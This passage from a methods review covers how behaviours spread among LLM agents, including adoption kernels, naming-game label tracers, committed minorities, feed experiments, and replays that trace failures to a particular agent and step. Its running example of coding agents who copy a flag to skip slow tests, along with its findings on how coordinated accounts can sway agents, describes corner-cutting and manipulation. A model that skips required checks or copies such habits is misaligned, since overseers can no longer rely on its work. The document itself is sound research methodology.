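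This makes it harder to apply Banerjee and Moghaddas' simulation more widely. The simulation converts every neighbourhood into a number out of ten, which is consistent as long as the agents always read "of your 10 peers". Agents that read "1 of your 6 peers" or "10 of your 60 peers" might respond differently.

The experimenters also had to allow for repeated exposure. Their agents decide again each time another contact shares the post. If *f*(*m*, *k*) is the probability of sharing at a single decision, the probability of having shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

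$$F(m,k) = 1-\prod_{m'=1}^{m}\left(1-f(m',k)\right)$$

Suppose an agent that has not yet shared does so with probability 0.1 when one contact has shared, 0.2 when two have and 0.4 when three have. If its contacts share one at a time and it decides once after each, the probability that it has shared by the third exposure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.57, not 0.4.

Group size matters even when everybody sees everybody else. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents a list of all the others' opinions on an arbitrary choice between two options. If *m* now stands for the average opinion, from −1 to 1, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

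$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right]$$

where β is the strength with which agents follow the majority. If everyone updates once, the average opinion moves from *m* to about tanh(β*m*). In a group of 100 split 55 to 45, *m* is 0.1. With β = 1.5 it grows to 0.149, and with β = 0.8 it shrinks to 0.080, so a majority can build on itself only if β is above 1.

For most models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that full agreement became unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this limit to errors in perceiving proportions, since an agent that judged them perfectly would respond to a 60% majority equally strongly in a list of any length. A kernel measured in a small group could therefore predict a consensus that a large group never reaches. Group structure also matters, and *Network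 topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that experiments in which any agent can meet any other often overstate how well a consensus resists a committed minority.

### Memory and the content of messages

The close match in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* depended on agents that had no memory and saw nothing about their contacts except the count. The formula for repeated exposure assumes each decision is independent of earlier ones. An agent that remembers declining twice might decline again to stay consistent, or might give in because the post keeps reappearing, and the kernel for a single decision can't predict which.

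In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash moved about a plane and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with nearby agents. As their memory grew longer, the population went from stable groups of cooperators to groups that formed and collapsed, and then to scattered agents that refused to cooperate. A kernel that left out memory would predict the same behaviour at every memory length.

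Real peers also give reasons, but Banerjee and Moghaddas' agents only read a report of how many peers accepted a claim. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) showed a model the answer and explanation of a peer that disagreed with it, then asked it to reconsider. One peer was often enough to shift the model's answer. In most pairings of models, the score for the shift towards the peer's answer was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Being asked to reconsider may itself have caused some of this shift.

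Models could shift even when they were sure of an answer. Gemma 27B gave the same answer in every repetition for 99.95% of the texts in a sarcasm test, but its average shift was 0.89. On average, 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task, instead made the model favour its original answer more strongly. The size of the shift depended more on the listener than on the speaker, so measuring each model's response is worthwhile. But Laustsen and colleagues also found patterns specific to each pairing, so a kernel for one model surrounded by copies of itself may not hold in a mixed team.

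Prediction is still possible when agents exchange written messages. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, that exchanged short arguments over eight rounds. They fitted a response rule to the observed opinion changes, and it predicted how groups would behave on new questions and unfamiliar networks. The agents saw only the latest round's messages, which limited the role of memory. On mathematics questions, agents with the correct answer influenced others more than agents with the wrong one, so content mattered and a count of peers would have missed part of the influence. Because the experimenters did not set the neighbours' opinions, the fitted rule supports forecasts better than causal claims.

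A more accurate rule for individuals doesn't always improve the forecast for a group. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these runs. Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved the prediction of an agent's next opinion in all 16 settings, but how much it helped the group forecast depended on which questions and networks were new. A forecast from the starting state has to use its own predictions as the next round's input, so small errors can build up. In further experiments, a simple two-state model fitted to the first three rounds did better than a more detailed network model adjusted to the same rounds.

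Researchers can use such failures to find out what a kernel is missing. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* suggests starting with a single response curve, then measuring one for each persona, then letting the response depend on an agent's history, and stopping when the predicted and simulated populations agree. If the forecast becomes accurate only once history is included, the spread depended on what agents remembered as well as how many of their peers had adopted the behaviour.

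## Experiments on whole populations: seeded labels and assigned feeds

An adoption kernel describes an agent that only reads about its peers in a sentence of its prompt. When the peers are real agents, interference returns. In the earlier example, a note sent to five of ten agents also reached the other five, so comparing the two groups showed no effect even though all ten agents had changed.

The same comparison can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose ten agents share a server with time for only five full test runs an hour, and five randomly chosen agents get a note on how to reserve a slot. Those five take all the slots, so the note seems to raise the share of agents that run the full tests from 0% to 100%. But five agents would still have run them if all ten had got the note, or if none had.

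An operator deciding whether to send the note to everyone needs to compare a population in which every agent gets it with one in which no agent does:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\bar Y\mid do(\text{all treated})]-\mathbb{E}[\bar Y\mid do(\text{none treated})]$$

where Ȳ is the average outcome across the population. With software agents, an experimenter might start 40 copies of the ten-agent team, send the note to every agent in 20 randomly chosen copies, and compare the averages. Agents in the same copy can influence each other freely, because each copy counts as one observation. The experiment therefore has 40 observations, not 400. The copies must also be separate, since interference would return if they all wrote to one log or queued for one server.

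Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, built a simulated social network of 20,000 language-model agents to repeat a Facebook experiment on election messages. They ran it with no message, with a reminder to vote, and with a reminder that also showed which contacts intended to vote. A simulator can run the same society under every treatment, so statisticians can check their estimates against the true effect. They can't do this with the real experiment, which happened only once. As on Facebook, the reminder that showed contacts raised turnout more than the plain one, but the effects differed in size. Simulating a population this large takes a lot of computation, and five repetitions took over 3 million model calls.

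The two main alternatives for experimenters with only one population are exposure mapping and cluster randomisation. An exposure mapping replaces the full list of who got the note with a few conditions that should matter to an agent, such as "didn't get the note, but at least one contact did". The analyst then compares agents in different conditions, adjusting for how likely each agent was to be in each condition. This works poorly in dense networks. If every agent has a 50% chance of getting the note, an agent with two contacts has a 1 in 8 chance that neither it nor they get it. With nine contacts the chance is 1 in 1,024, so a ten-agent team in which everyone talks to everyone will almost never have untouched agents for comparison. In cluster randomisation, the experimenter divides the population into groups with few links between them and treats whole groups. The estimate becomes less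 reliable as the number of links between groups increases.

### Whose label wins?

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, ran many copies of mixed populations to find out which model's habit the others adopt. Each population had 24 agents, eight from each of three models in one family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. The agents played a naming game in which a randomly chosen speaker said one label and a randomly chosen listener added it to a memory of the last 20 labels it had heard. The prompt listed the three permitted labels in random order and did not mention a reward or a goal of agreeing.

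At the start, the experimenters filled each agent's memory with its own model's label, a meaningless string such as "fmhja" for Opus or "vokhg" for Haiku. The labels act as tracers, because a population that ends up saying "fmhja" has adopted the Opus agents' label. The tracer is imperfect, since all three labels appear in every prompt and a Haiku agent could say "fmhja" without having heard it from another agent. A string that appeared in no prompt could only have come from another agent.

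Minegishi and colleagues ran 108 trials for each of seven model families, with three models per family. In every family, the more capable a model was, the more often its label won. If the models in each family were interchangeable, this order would appear in all seven about once in 280,000 attempts.

They also ran populations with two labels, 12 agents of each model and a memory of six labels:

| Larger and smaller model | Trials won by the larger model, out of 48 | Share |
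|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 32 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B and E4B | 32 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B and 35B | 40 | 0.83 |

(An appendix also gives 0.73 for the Gemma pair in what looks like the same condition, a difference of three trials.)

In a mix of three models of about the same size from different families, the shares were 0.39 for Gemma 4 31B, 0.36 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.25 for Qwen 3.5 27B. Even with 108 trials, chance would produce shares at least this uneven about one time in six. Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5 had almost equal shares, although they score 85.2 and 69.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Benchmark scores may therefore be a poor guide to the relative influence of models from different families.

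The labels needed counterbalancing, because a meaningless label can still have an advantage. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of agents running the same model choose between the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from a coin flip, yet all 40 populations settled on M. The agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.85, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q with probability only 0.45.

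Minegishi and colleagues dealt with this by rotating the labels. In the two-label runs, they used 12 pairs of labels and gave each label to the larger model in half of the trials. In the three-label runs, they gave each label to each model in turn. If one label always won whichever model had it, rotation would give each of two models half of the wins, so an attractive label could hide a difference between models but couldn't create one.

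### Influence without persuasion

The experimenters chose which model started with each label, so we can conclude that this choice affects which label wins. The results don't show that size is the reason, because models in a family also differ in their training, and the three Gemini models differ by generation.

Larger models also can't have won by sending more persuasive messages, because every message was a bare label and a listener couldn't tell whether "fmhja" came from Opus or Haiku. The models could differ only in how often they said each label they remembered and how readily they switched. In three-label Gemma populations of 24, increasing the memory from six labels to 20 raised the large model's win rate from 42% of trials to 83%. A longer memory retains the original label for longer, which helps a model that tends to repeat whatever it has seen most.

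Minegishi and colleagues call this tendency assertion strength, *w*. For two labels, an agent whose memory contains a share *s* of one label says that label with probability

$$x = s + w\,s(1-s)(2s-1)$$

If *w* is zero, an agent with 60% of one label in memory says that label 60% of the time. For Gemma 4, the fitted *w* was 2.52 for the smallest model and 3.44 for the largest, which raises the figure to 72% and 77% respectively. In all three open-weight families, *w* increased with model size, and ranking the models by *w* gave the same order as ranking them by wins. For the commercial models, the same method couldn't distinguish the large model from the middle one.

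Minegishi and colleagues estimated *w* from the same runs whose winners it was meant to explain, and they describe the match as a consistency check, not a prediction. The theory built on *w* also does badly in the 7–9% of trials that the smallest model won, where populations often moved in the opposite direction to its prediction. They also asked 18 models, outside any population, which label they would say given each of 66 memories. It seems the researchers could run a fairer test by fitting *w* to those answers and then predicting the winners of new runs.

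### Agents that never change their answer

A committed minority is the extreme case of the same asymmetry, because its members keep using one convention whatever they hear. Flint Ashery and colleagues used such agents to measure how stable a convention is. Pairs of agents simultaneously chose a letter as a name, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The experimenters started every agent with a memory of complete agreement on one letter, then added committed agents that always chose the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn the consensus.

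| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

For comparison, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports a critical mass of about 25% in an experiment with 194 people in ten groups.

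The zero shows why the experiment needs a control without committed agents. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q by themselves, so an investigator who added a single M player and saw the population switch would have wrongly attributed the switch to that player. In the other cases, the consensus held without committed agents, so it is reasonable to conclude that adding them caused the switch.

The exact thresholds are less certain. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran each condition ten times, or three times for Llama 3 70B. Even if the population switches in every run, the true probability of switching could be as low as 74% with ten runs and 37% with three (the lower limits of one-sided 95% intervals). For the models other than Llama 3 70B, the population also had to switch within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

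Critics argued that the results could come from the naming game appearing in the models' training data, and that repeating a word that has just worked is trivial for a model. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that repetition alone explains neither the preference for particular words nor the tipping points. The objection matters for whether models invent conventions, but much less for whether behaviours spread, because adding committed agents changed what the other agents did, regardless of where they had learned to behave that way.

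### Changing what everybody reads

Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, changed the channel between agents instead of their starting beliefs. Their testbed, PV-SST, imitates a small social platform. Twelve agents with different personas write short posts about a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-generated content. They also vote on each other's posts and update their own stance, from −3 for strong opposition to +3 for strong support. This continues for six rounds, starting from an even balance of opinions. There were four conditions:

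- No feed: agents see only the topic and their persona.
- Peer feed: from the second round, each agent sees five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes.
- One source: four ordinary posts and one from an account that argues for a fixed side.
- Four sources: the same, but the argued post comes from one of four such accounts.

A block consists of one population in each condition, all with the same model, topic and random seed. Usman and Williamson ran 112 blocks, or 448 trials, with 64 blocks spread across four small open-weight models and 48 across three larger ones. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before looking at the results, and they compared populations only within a block, so that differences between models and topics would not affect the comparisons. They treated the block as the unit of analysis, although the agents wrote more than 35,000 posts.

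| Difference between populations | Small models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, peer feed minus no feed | +0.0082 (0.0043 to 0.0121) | +0.0109 (0.0069 to 0.0151) |
| Shift towards the argued side, four sources minus one | +0.057 (−0.009 to 0.125) | −0.040 (−0.113 to 0.035) |

(The brackets give 95% intervals.)

Word similarity runs from 0, for two posts with no words in common, to 1, for posts with the same mix of words. The peer feed raised it in six of the seven models and, on average, for all four topics. The increase is small, but the measure may understate it because it gives less weight to words that appear in more posts. The weights are set separately for each population, so a word that all 12 agents had picked up would count for less. Similar wording also doesn't mean similar opinions, since two agents can use the same phrase to argue opposite sides. Word similarity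 was a secondary outcome, and Usman and Williamson didn't correct its p-values for the number of outcomes. The result is still fairly convincing because it appeared separately in both sets of models.

It is less clear which aspect of the feed caused the increase. Unlike agents without a feed, agents with one saw peers' posts and saw them ranked by likes. Usman and Williamson point out that the experiment can't separate these two effects, and suggest adding a feed in random order. A feed of posts from a different population would be another useful control, because reading any five posts about content labels might steer agents towards the same vocabulary. If those posts raised similarity just as much, the increase would depend little on what the agents' own peers had written.

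### What matched exposure rules out

Usman and Williamson had registered the comparison between one source and four as their main test. On a real platform, four coordinated accounts usually post more than one account does and reach more people, so a campaign's success might be due to volume. PV-SST shows each of the 12 agents one argued post in each of five rounds, for a total of 60 in both conditions. If each of four accounts had reached every agent in every round, the total would have been 240. The side, the instructions for writing the argument and the length of the feed are also the same in both conditions.

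When exposure was equal, four sources had no reliable advantage. The estimate for the small models is equivalent to one agent in the group of 12 moving by about 0.7 of a point, and the upper limit of the interval is equivalent to that agent moving by 1.5 points. A large general advantage is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a small one is possible.

Apart from the number of accounts, the matched conditions differed only in the variety of wording. Four accounts write four versions of the argument, so agents read different wordings in the same round, whereas a single account shows everyone the same text. Matching also removed one of the main ways several sources might persuade, because each agent saw only one argued post at a time and so never saw four accounts agreeing. The kernels in the previous section rose with the number of peers in view, which this experiment held at one, so its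 result doesn't conflict with complex contagion.

### Where a behaviour came from and what let it spread

Experimenters can use a seeded label to trace where the winning behaviour started. Minegishi and colleagues kept the channel the same throughout, so their runs can't show what a different channel would have done. Assigning feeds lets experimenters measure the channel's effect on the whole population, but they can't tell from a rise in similarity whose words the other agents took up. An experimenter could combine the two designs by planting an unusual phrase in one agent's first post and then assigning some populations a feed and others none.

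Exact strings also avoid a measurement problem that Usman and Williamson had in an earlier, exploratory stage, when they tried to detect whether agents repeated misinformation. A keyword search found no cases, although some posts closely restated the claim. They then used two language models to label which side agents had taken, but the two sets of labels matched only 43.6% of the time and gave opposite directions for the treatment's effect. Real habits are often more like a paraphrased claim than a fixed string such as "fmhja", so an experiment on them may need people to check a sample.

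Neither design traces a behaviour from one agent to the next. When 16 agents in a population switch from their own label to the Opus agents' label, the final count doesn't show whether they picked it up directly from the Opus agents or from each other.

### How many populations are enough?

The number of paired populations needed depends on how much populations differ by chance, which can be estimated from the published intervals for PV-SST. For word similarity, the difference between two paired populations had a standard deviation of about 0.016, so about 30 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.0082 at the usual 0.05 level. The difference in stance varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. Detecting an advantage of 0.057 for four sources would take about 180 pairs, nearly three times as many as Usman and Williamson had for the small models.

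Where a population always settles on one winner, its size matters too. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied naming games among copies of one model. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents, either of two labels could win. In groups of 800, the same label won consistently. Tanaka explains this with a theory in which agents learn from each other's randomly chosen words, so that an early accident can grow into a consensus. In a large group the accidents tend to cancel out, and even a weak preference decides the result. With one label per message, the chance that the preferred label wins is about

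$$P \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-Nh/\alpha}}$$

where *N* is the number of agents, *h* the strength of the preference and α how far one message moves the listener. The table assumes that α is 0.2 and that the preference raises a speaker's odds of saying the label by only 1% (*h* = 0.01). The last column gives the number of populations needed for an 80% chance or better of showing that one label has an advantage.

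| Agents in each population | Chance that the preferred label wins | Populations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.60 | about 200 |
| 24 | 0.77 | about 25 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6 |

Three runs, or even ten, could therefore easily miss a real preference in a small population. But larger populations take longer to agree. In Tanaka's experiments, the number of interactions grew roughly with the square of the population's size, so using fewer, larger populations doesn't necessarily save money.

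Many runs at one population size may also be a poor guide to results at another. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated 1,000 populations for each condition. To make this practical, they recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then drew from those probabilities instead of calling the model. The size at which one word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay", so even a thousand tests on pairs of agents would have predicted the wrong winner for a population of 24.

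The effect of size also seems to differ between models. De Marzo and colleagues found that the pull of the majority usually weakened as groups grew. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that in Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini this pull stayed about the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the bias towards one option tended to shrink. An operator who plans to run 500 agents should therefore test at least some populations of that size.

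Populations near a tipping point need the most repetitions. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* used 100 runs at each of 12 starting fractions of sharers, and its theory shows how small differences grow. If each extra sharer leads on average to *g* further sharers, a small change in how agents respond has its effect multiplied by

$$1+g+g^2+\dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

The multiplier is 2 when *g* is 0.5 and 10 when *g* is 0.9. A slight rewording of the prompt could then change the outcome more than the treatment being tested does. Simulations from a measured response curve can replace most of the real runs, but only for agents as simple as the ones in that study.

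For agents that remember and write to each other, it makes sense to run perhaps 20 untreated copies of the population first. If most end near the same value, the experimenter can use their spread to calculate how many treated and untreated populations are needed. If the results form two peaks, as the simulated cascades in the previous section did, few populations are near the average, and the experimenter should instead compare how many treated and untreated populations tipped.

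## Replaying runs and learning causal graphs

Experiments on whole populations show what usually happens when somebody changes a label or a feed. An operator whose agents have already stopped running the slow tests has a narrower question, which is what caused it in that particular run. The operator can investigate this with replays, restarting the run from a saved point with one thing changed. For the ten coding agents, a set of replays might go like this:

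1. Restore the team as it was just before the first agent's message about the flag reached the others.
2. Deliver the message, let the agents work for an hour and record who uses the flag. Do this many times.
3. Restore the same moment equally often, but delete the message or replace it with a harmless one.
4. Compare how often the behaviour appears in the two sets of replays, or arms.

Step 2 is easy to skip but necessary, because the original run shows only one random outcome with the message. The agents might have behaved differently on a second run even if nobody had changed anything.

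A harmless replacement is often a better control than a deletion, for the same reason as with trained agents that receive only zeros. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, also suggest correcting an error, inserting one that never occurred, or attributing the same words to a different source. They cite an experiment in which relabelling the source of a wrong claim changed the rate at which models explicitly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points. An operator could relabel the source of a recommendation to test whether agents copied the flag because of who recommended it.

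### The cost of randomness

If the behaviour appears in a share $p_1$ of replays with the message and $p_2$ without it, the number of replays needed in each arm is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Adoption with the message | Adoption without it | Replays per arm |
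|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | about 30 |
| 40% | 25% | about 150 |
| 40% | 35% | about 1,470 |

Telling 40% from 25% therefore takes about 300 replays in total. If each of ten agents makes 50 model calls per replay, testing one message takes 150,000 calls.

Using the same random numbers in both arms can make the comparison more precise because less of the difference is due to chance. However, Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that this is hard with language models once the edited and unedited contexts diverge.

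### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of deleting a message on a receiver's behaviour comes from the receiver not reading it. The total effect also includes any influence on the receiver from other agents acting differently because of the deletion.

Suppose agent A sends a note about the flag to B and C, and B may then recommend the flag to C. B recommends it 80% of the time if it got A's note and 20% otherwise. C adopts the flag with probability 10% if it reads neither message, 30% if it reads only A's, 40% if only B's and 60% if both.

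To measure the direct effect, the operator keeps B's recommendation as it was in the original run and hides A's note from C alone. C's probability of adopting falls from 60% to 40%, a direct effect of 20 points. To measure the total effect, the operator deletes the note for both agents and lets B respond. C then adopts the flag in 16% of replays instead of 54%, a total effect of 38 points. The other 18 points come from influence that passed through B. An operator planning to filter A's messages to everyone needs the total effect, while the direct effect shows how much of the influence went straight from A's note to C.

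Editing a message also doesn't undo what its sender did elsewhere. If A had already added the flag to a shared script, C could still pick it up there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that measuring the total effect then requires restarting from before the event, or changing both the history and the environment.

### What a saved run must contain

A log of messages is rarely enough for a replay. The operator has to restore, or at least control:

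- each agent's memory, instructions and conversation so far, including messages still waiting for delivery
- shared files, databases and the state of every tool
- the answers of outside services, such as a search engine whose results have since changed
- the exact model version and its sampling settings
- clocks and random-number generators

Outside services are especially hard to replay. The operator can record their responses and play them back, but an agent that behaves differently in the replay may send a request that has no recorded response.

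Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how an incomplete save can go unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls fail at random, then continued from each state with a fixed program instead of a language model. In the version that reused each state's random seed, five copies restored from the same save always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The save had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem, so an operator should also compare unedited replays with the original run. The final task result never changed in these tests, and nobody has measured how much such errors affect language-model agents.

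You can estimate how often a behaviour appears without replaying runs exactly, as long as the probabilities are right. Exact replay may not be possible with hosted models, because Shah notes that their output can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice. A local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed did replay exactly.

### Finding the decisive agent and step

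Researchers mostly use replays to find out why a team of agents failed at a task, but the same method can also help find out where a habit came from. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced the Who&When benchmark, defines a decisive error as the earliest action that, if corrected, would turn failure into success, and identifies it by agent and step.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for decisive errors by re-running failed teams. A language model given the right answer proposed a correction for the first step, and the team continued from there. If the team still failed, the model corrected the second step instead, and so on until a correction led to success. These re-runs, together with errors inserted into successful runs, produced more than 2,000 labelled failures. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the agent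 and step responsible from the log alone. The table gives its accuracy on Who&When without access to the right answer.

| Model | Agent, hand-built teams | Step, hand-built teams | Agent, automatically built teams | Step, automatically built teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 39.5% | 3.5% | 60.3% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.4% | 6.9% | 65.1% | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 19.0% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
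| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |

The training helped a lot, but the model still named the wrong step in most runs. In the 58 runs from hand-built teams, it appears to have named the right step in only one more run than Claude did.

The labels from re-running may also be less reliable than they look. As published, the algorithm re-runs each correction only once, so a lucky success can end the search too early. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a dataset in which unguided re-runs repaired 6.9% of failures. At that rate, if the real error were at step 11, about half of the searches would stop by luck at one of the first ten steps.

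In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested guesses about why runs failed by changing the runs and continuing them. They mainly studied Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator plans the work and instructs agents that browse the web, read files and run code. A language model divided each failed run into separate attempts and guessed what went wrong in each. It then rewrote the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions, and the agents continued from that point three times. A guess counted as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the new instruction but made little progress.

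| Tasks | Attempts tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

Many tests were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the new instruction. In one, the web agent had no way to jump to the bottom of a page. A later fix that included this ability let the team solve the task. Even a refuted guess may have been right, since the team could have made a second mistake later.

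Ma and colleagues compared the edited runs with the original failure, not with fresh unedited runs. The model that wrote the edits also saw the right answer, so its edits might have helped by hinting at it. Canale and Soulis avoid both problems. They restore the moment before a chosen step, replace one action and let the same agent continue, repeating this five times. They subtract the success rate of five replays that keep the original action from the success rate of these runs. They also delete any free text from the replacement action so that it can't contain advice.

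In a test on 62 failed runs by single agents, 13 models chose which step to change and what action to take instead, and the best of them raised the success rate by 51.3 points. Forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. The method has not been applied to teams of agents, and Canale and Soulis note that an effective repair need not be at the original cause. For example, an agent that misread a policy early on might still succeed if somebody made it read the policy again much later.

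The Who&When benchmark relies on human judgement to label the step that caused each failure. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of its cases and found the labelled step uncertain in 14, often because the team of agents had made several attempts that failed for different reasons. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Low accuracy on Who&When therefore partly reflects cases with no single right answer.

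Some methods described as counterfactual don't re-run anything. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a repair would have worked. CASPIAN flags suspected causes during a run, without a replay. Both can help decide which steps to test first.

Testing every step creates another problem when replays continue to the end. Suppose only the second of three steps matters. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so both seem to affect the outcome. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose redrawing still has a statistically clear effect. This works if the outcome is fixed after that step. But if a later step has even a small chance of rescuing the run, enough replays will make that chance statistically clear, and the rule will blame the later step instead.

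### Learning a causal graph with CAMO

Replays test a cause that somebody has already thought of. A causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, can suggest what to test. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CAMO*, use language models to build such a graph for an outcome *Y* of a whole simulated population, such as how polarised its opinions are. The work has five stages, each with its own agent:

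1. The first agent retrieves background texts and extracts possible causes of *Y*, keeping conflicting explanations as alternatives.
2. The second merges variables that mean the same thing, defines how to calculate each from the simulation's records, and chooses a working hypothesis.
3. The third selects variables that help to predict *Y* and applies a standard statistical method to find arrows between them.
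4. The fourth writes experiments for arrows whose direction the data can't settle.
5. The fifth runs the simulation in pairs that differ only in the variable under test, and confirms an arrow if the effect is consistent.

If the experiments contradict the working hypothesis, the agents revise it and repeat the process.

In the third stage, CAMO adds a variable *Z* to the set *V* of those already chosen if

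$$H(Y\mid V)-H(Y\mid V,Z)>\tau$$

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information between *Y* and *Z*, and τ is a threshold. Because the rule considers one variable at a time, it can miss two that are informative only together, as when *Y* is their XOR. CAMO then removes variables that have become redundant. The aim is to find the Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting *Y*.

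Yu and colleagues describe this boundary as sufficient for intervening as well as predicting, but it can include consequences of *Y*. The number of undetected bugs may help predict how many agents skip the slow tests, but fixing those bugs wouldn't make the agents run the tests again. To intervene, an operator also needs to know the directions of the arrows. CAMO's final graph adds the paths to the boundary from basic features of the agents and their environment.

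Yu and colleagues first tested CAMO on a simulated delivery platform whose true graph they knew. In the table, F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. An error is an arrow that is extra, missing, reversed or without a direction.

| Method | F1 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| PC, a standard statistical method | 0.26 | 23 |
| Efficient-CDLMs, language model only | 0.74 | 7 |
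| LLM-KBCI, statistics and a language model | 0.85 | 3 |
| CAMO with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.96 | 1 |
| CAMO with GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 2 |
| CAMO with Gemma3-27B | 0.80 | 6 |

The two other methods that use a language model also used DeepSeek-V3.2, so comparing them with CAMO on that model is fair. CAMO did better than both, but only on one graph, which seems to have just 13 arrows. With Gemma, CAMO did worse than LLM-KBCI.

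The next test used two existing simulations, Smallville and AgentSociety, whose true graphs are unknown. Yu and colleagues ran a random walk through the learned graph, repeatedly restarting it from *Y*, and ranked possible interventions by how often the walk visited each variable. They then checked whether the effective interventions ranked near the top.

| Outcome | Effective share of CAMO's top five | Best baseline | CAMO's average precision | Best baseline |
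|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination in Smallville | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Polarisation in AgentSociety | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Inflammatory messages in AgentSociety | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Average precision is higher when effective interventions appear earlier in the list. For Smallville, the scores are consistent with a list containing only three effective interventions, which CAMO ranked second, third and fourth. If so, CAMO found all three, but the test was small. The ranking reflects how closely a variable is connected to the outcome, not how much changing it would help, so an operator would still need replays to compare the top candidates.

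Because CAMO treats each complete simulation as one observation, its graph can't show which agent passed a habit to which. It might show, for example, that larger channels lead to more skipped tests, but not that the third agent copied the first.

### When prior knowledge misleads

CAMO's success depends more on what the language model already knows or finds in background texts than on its experiments. In a separate comparison with GPT-5 mini, removing the first two stages, which draw on this knowledge, lowered the F1 for the Markov boundary from 0.80 to zero and raised the number of errors in the graph from 5 to 23. Removing the experiments left the boundary score unchanged and raised the number of errors to 10.

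This is reasonable for a delivery platform, which people have written about at length, but populations of AI agents may behave in ways that no text describes. A model trained on writing about human polarisation might suggest like-minded contacts as the cause when the agents were reacting to the order of options in their prompt. The experiments can reject an arrow that CAMO proposes, but they can't test a variable that it never included. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's prior knowledge and that unrecorded common causes are a risk.

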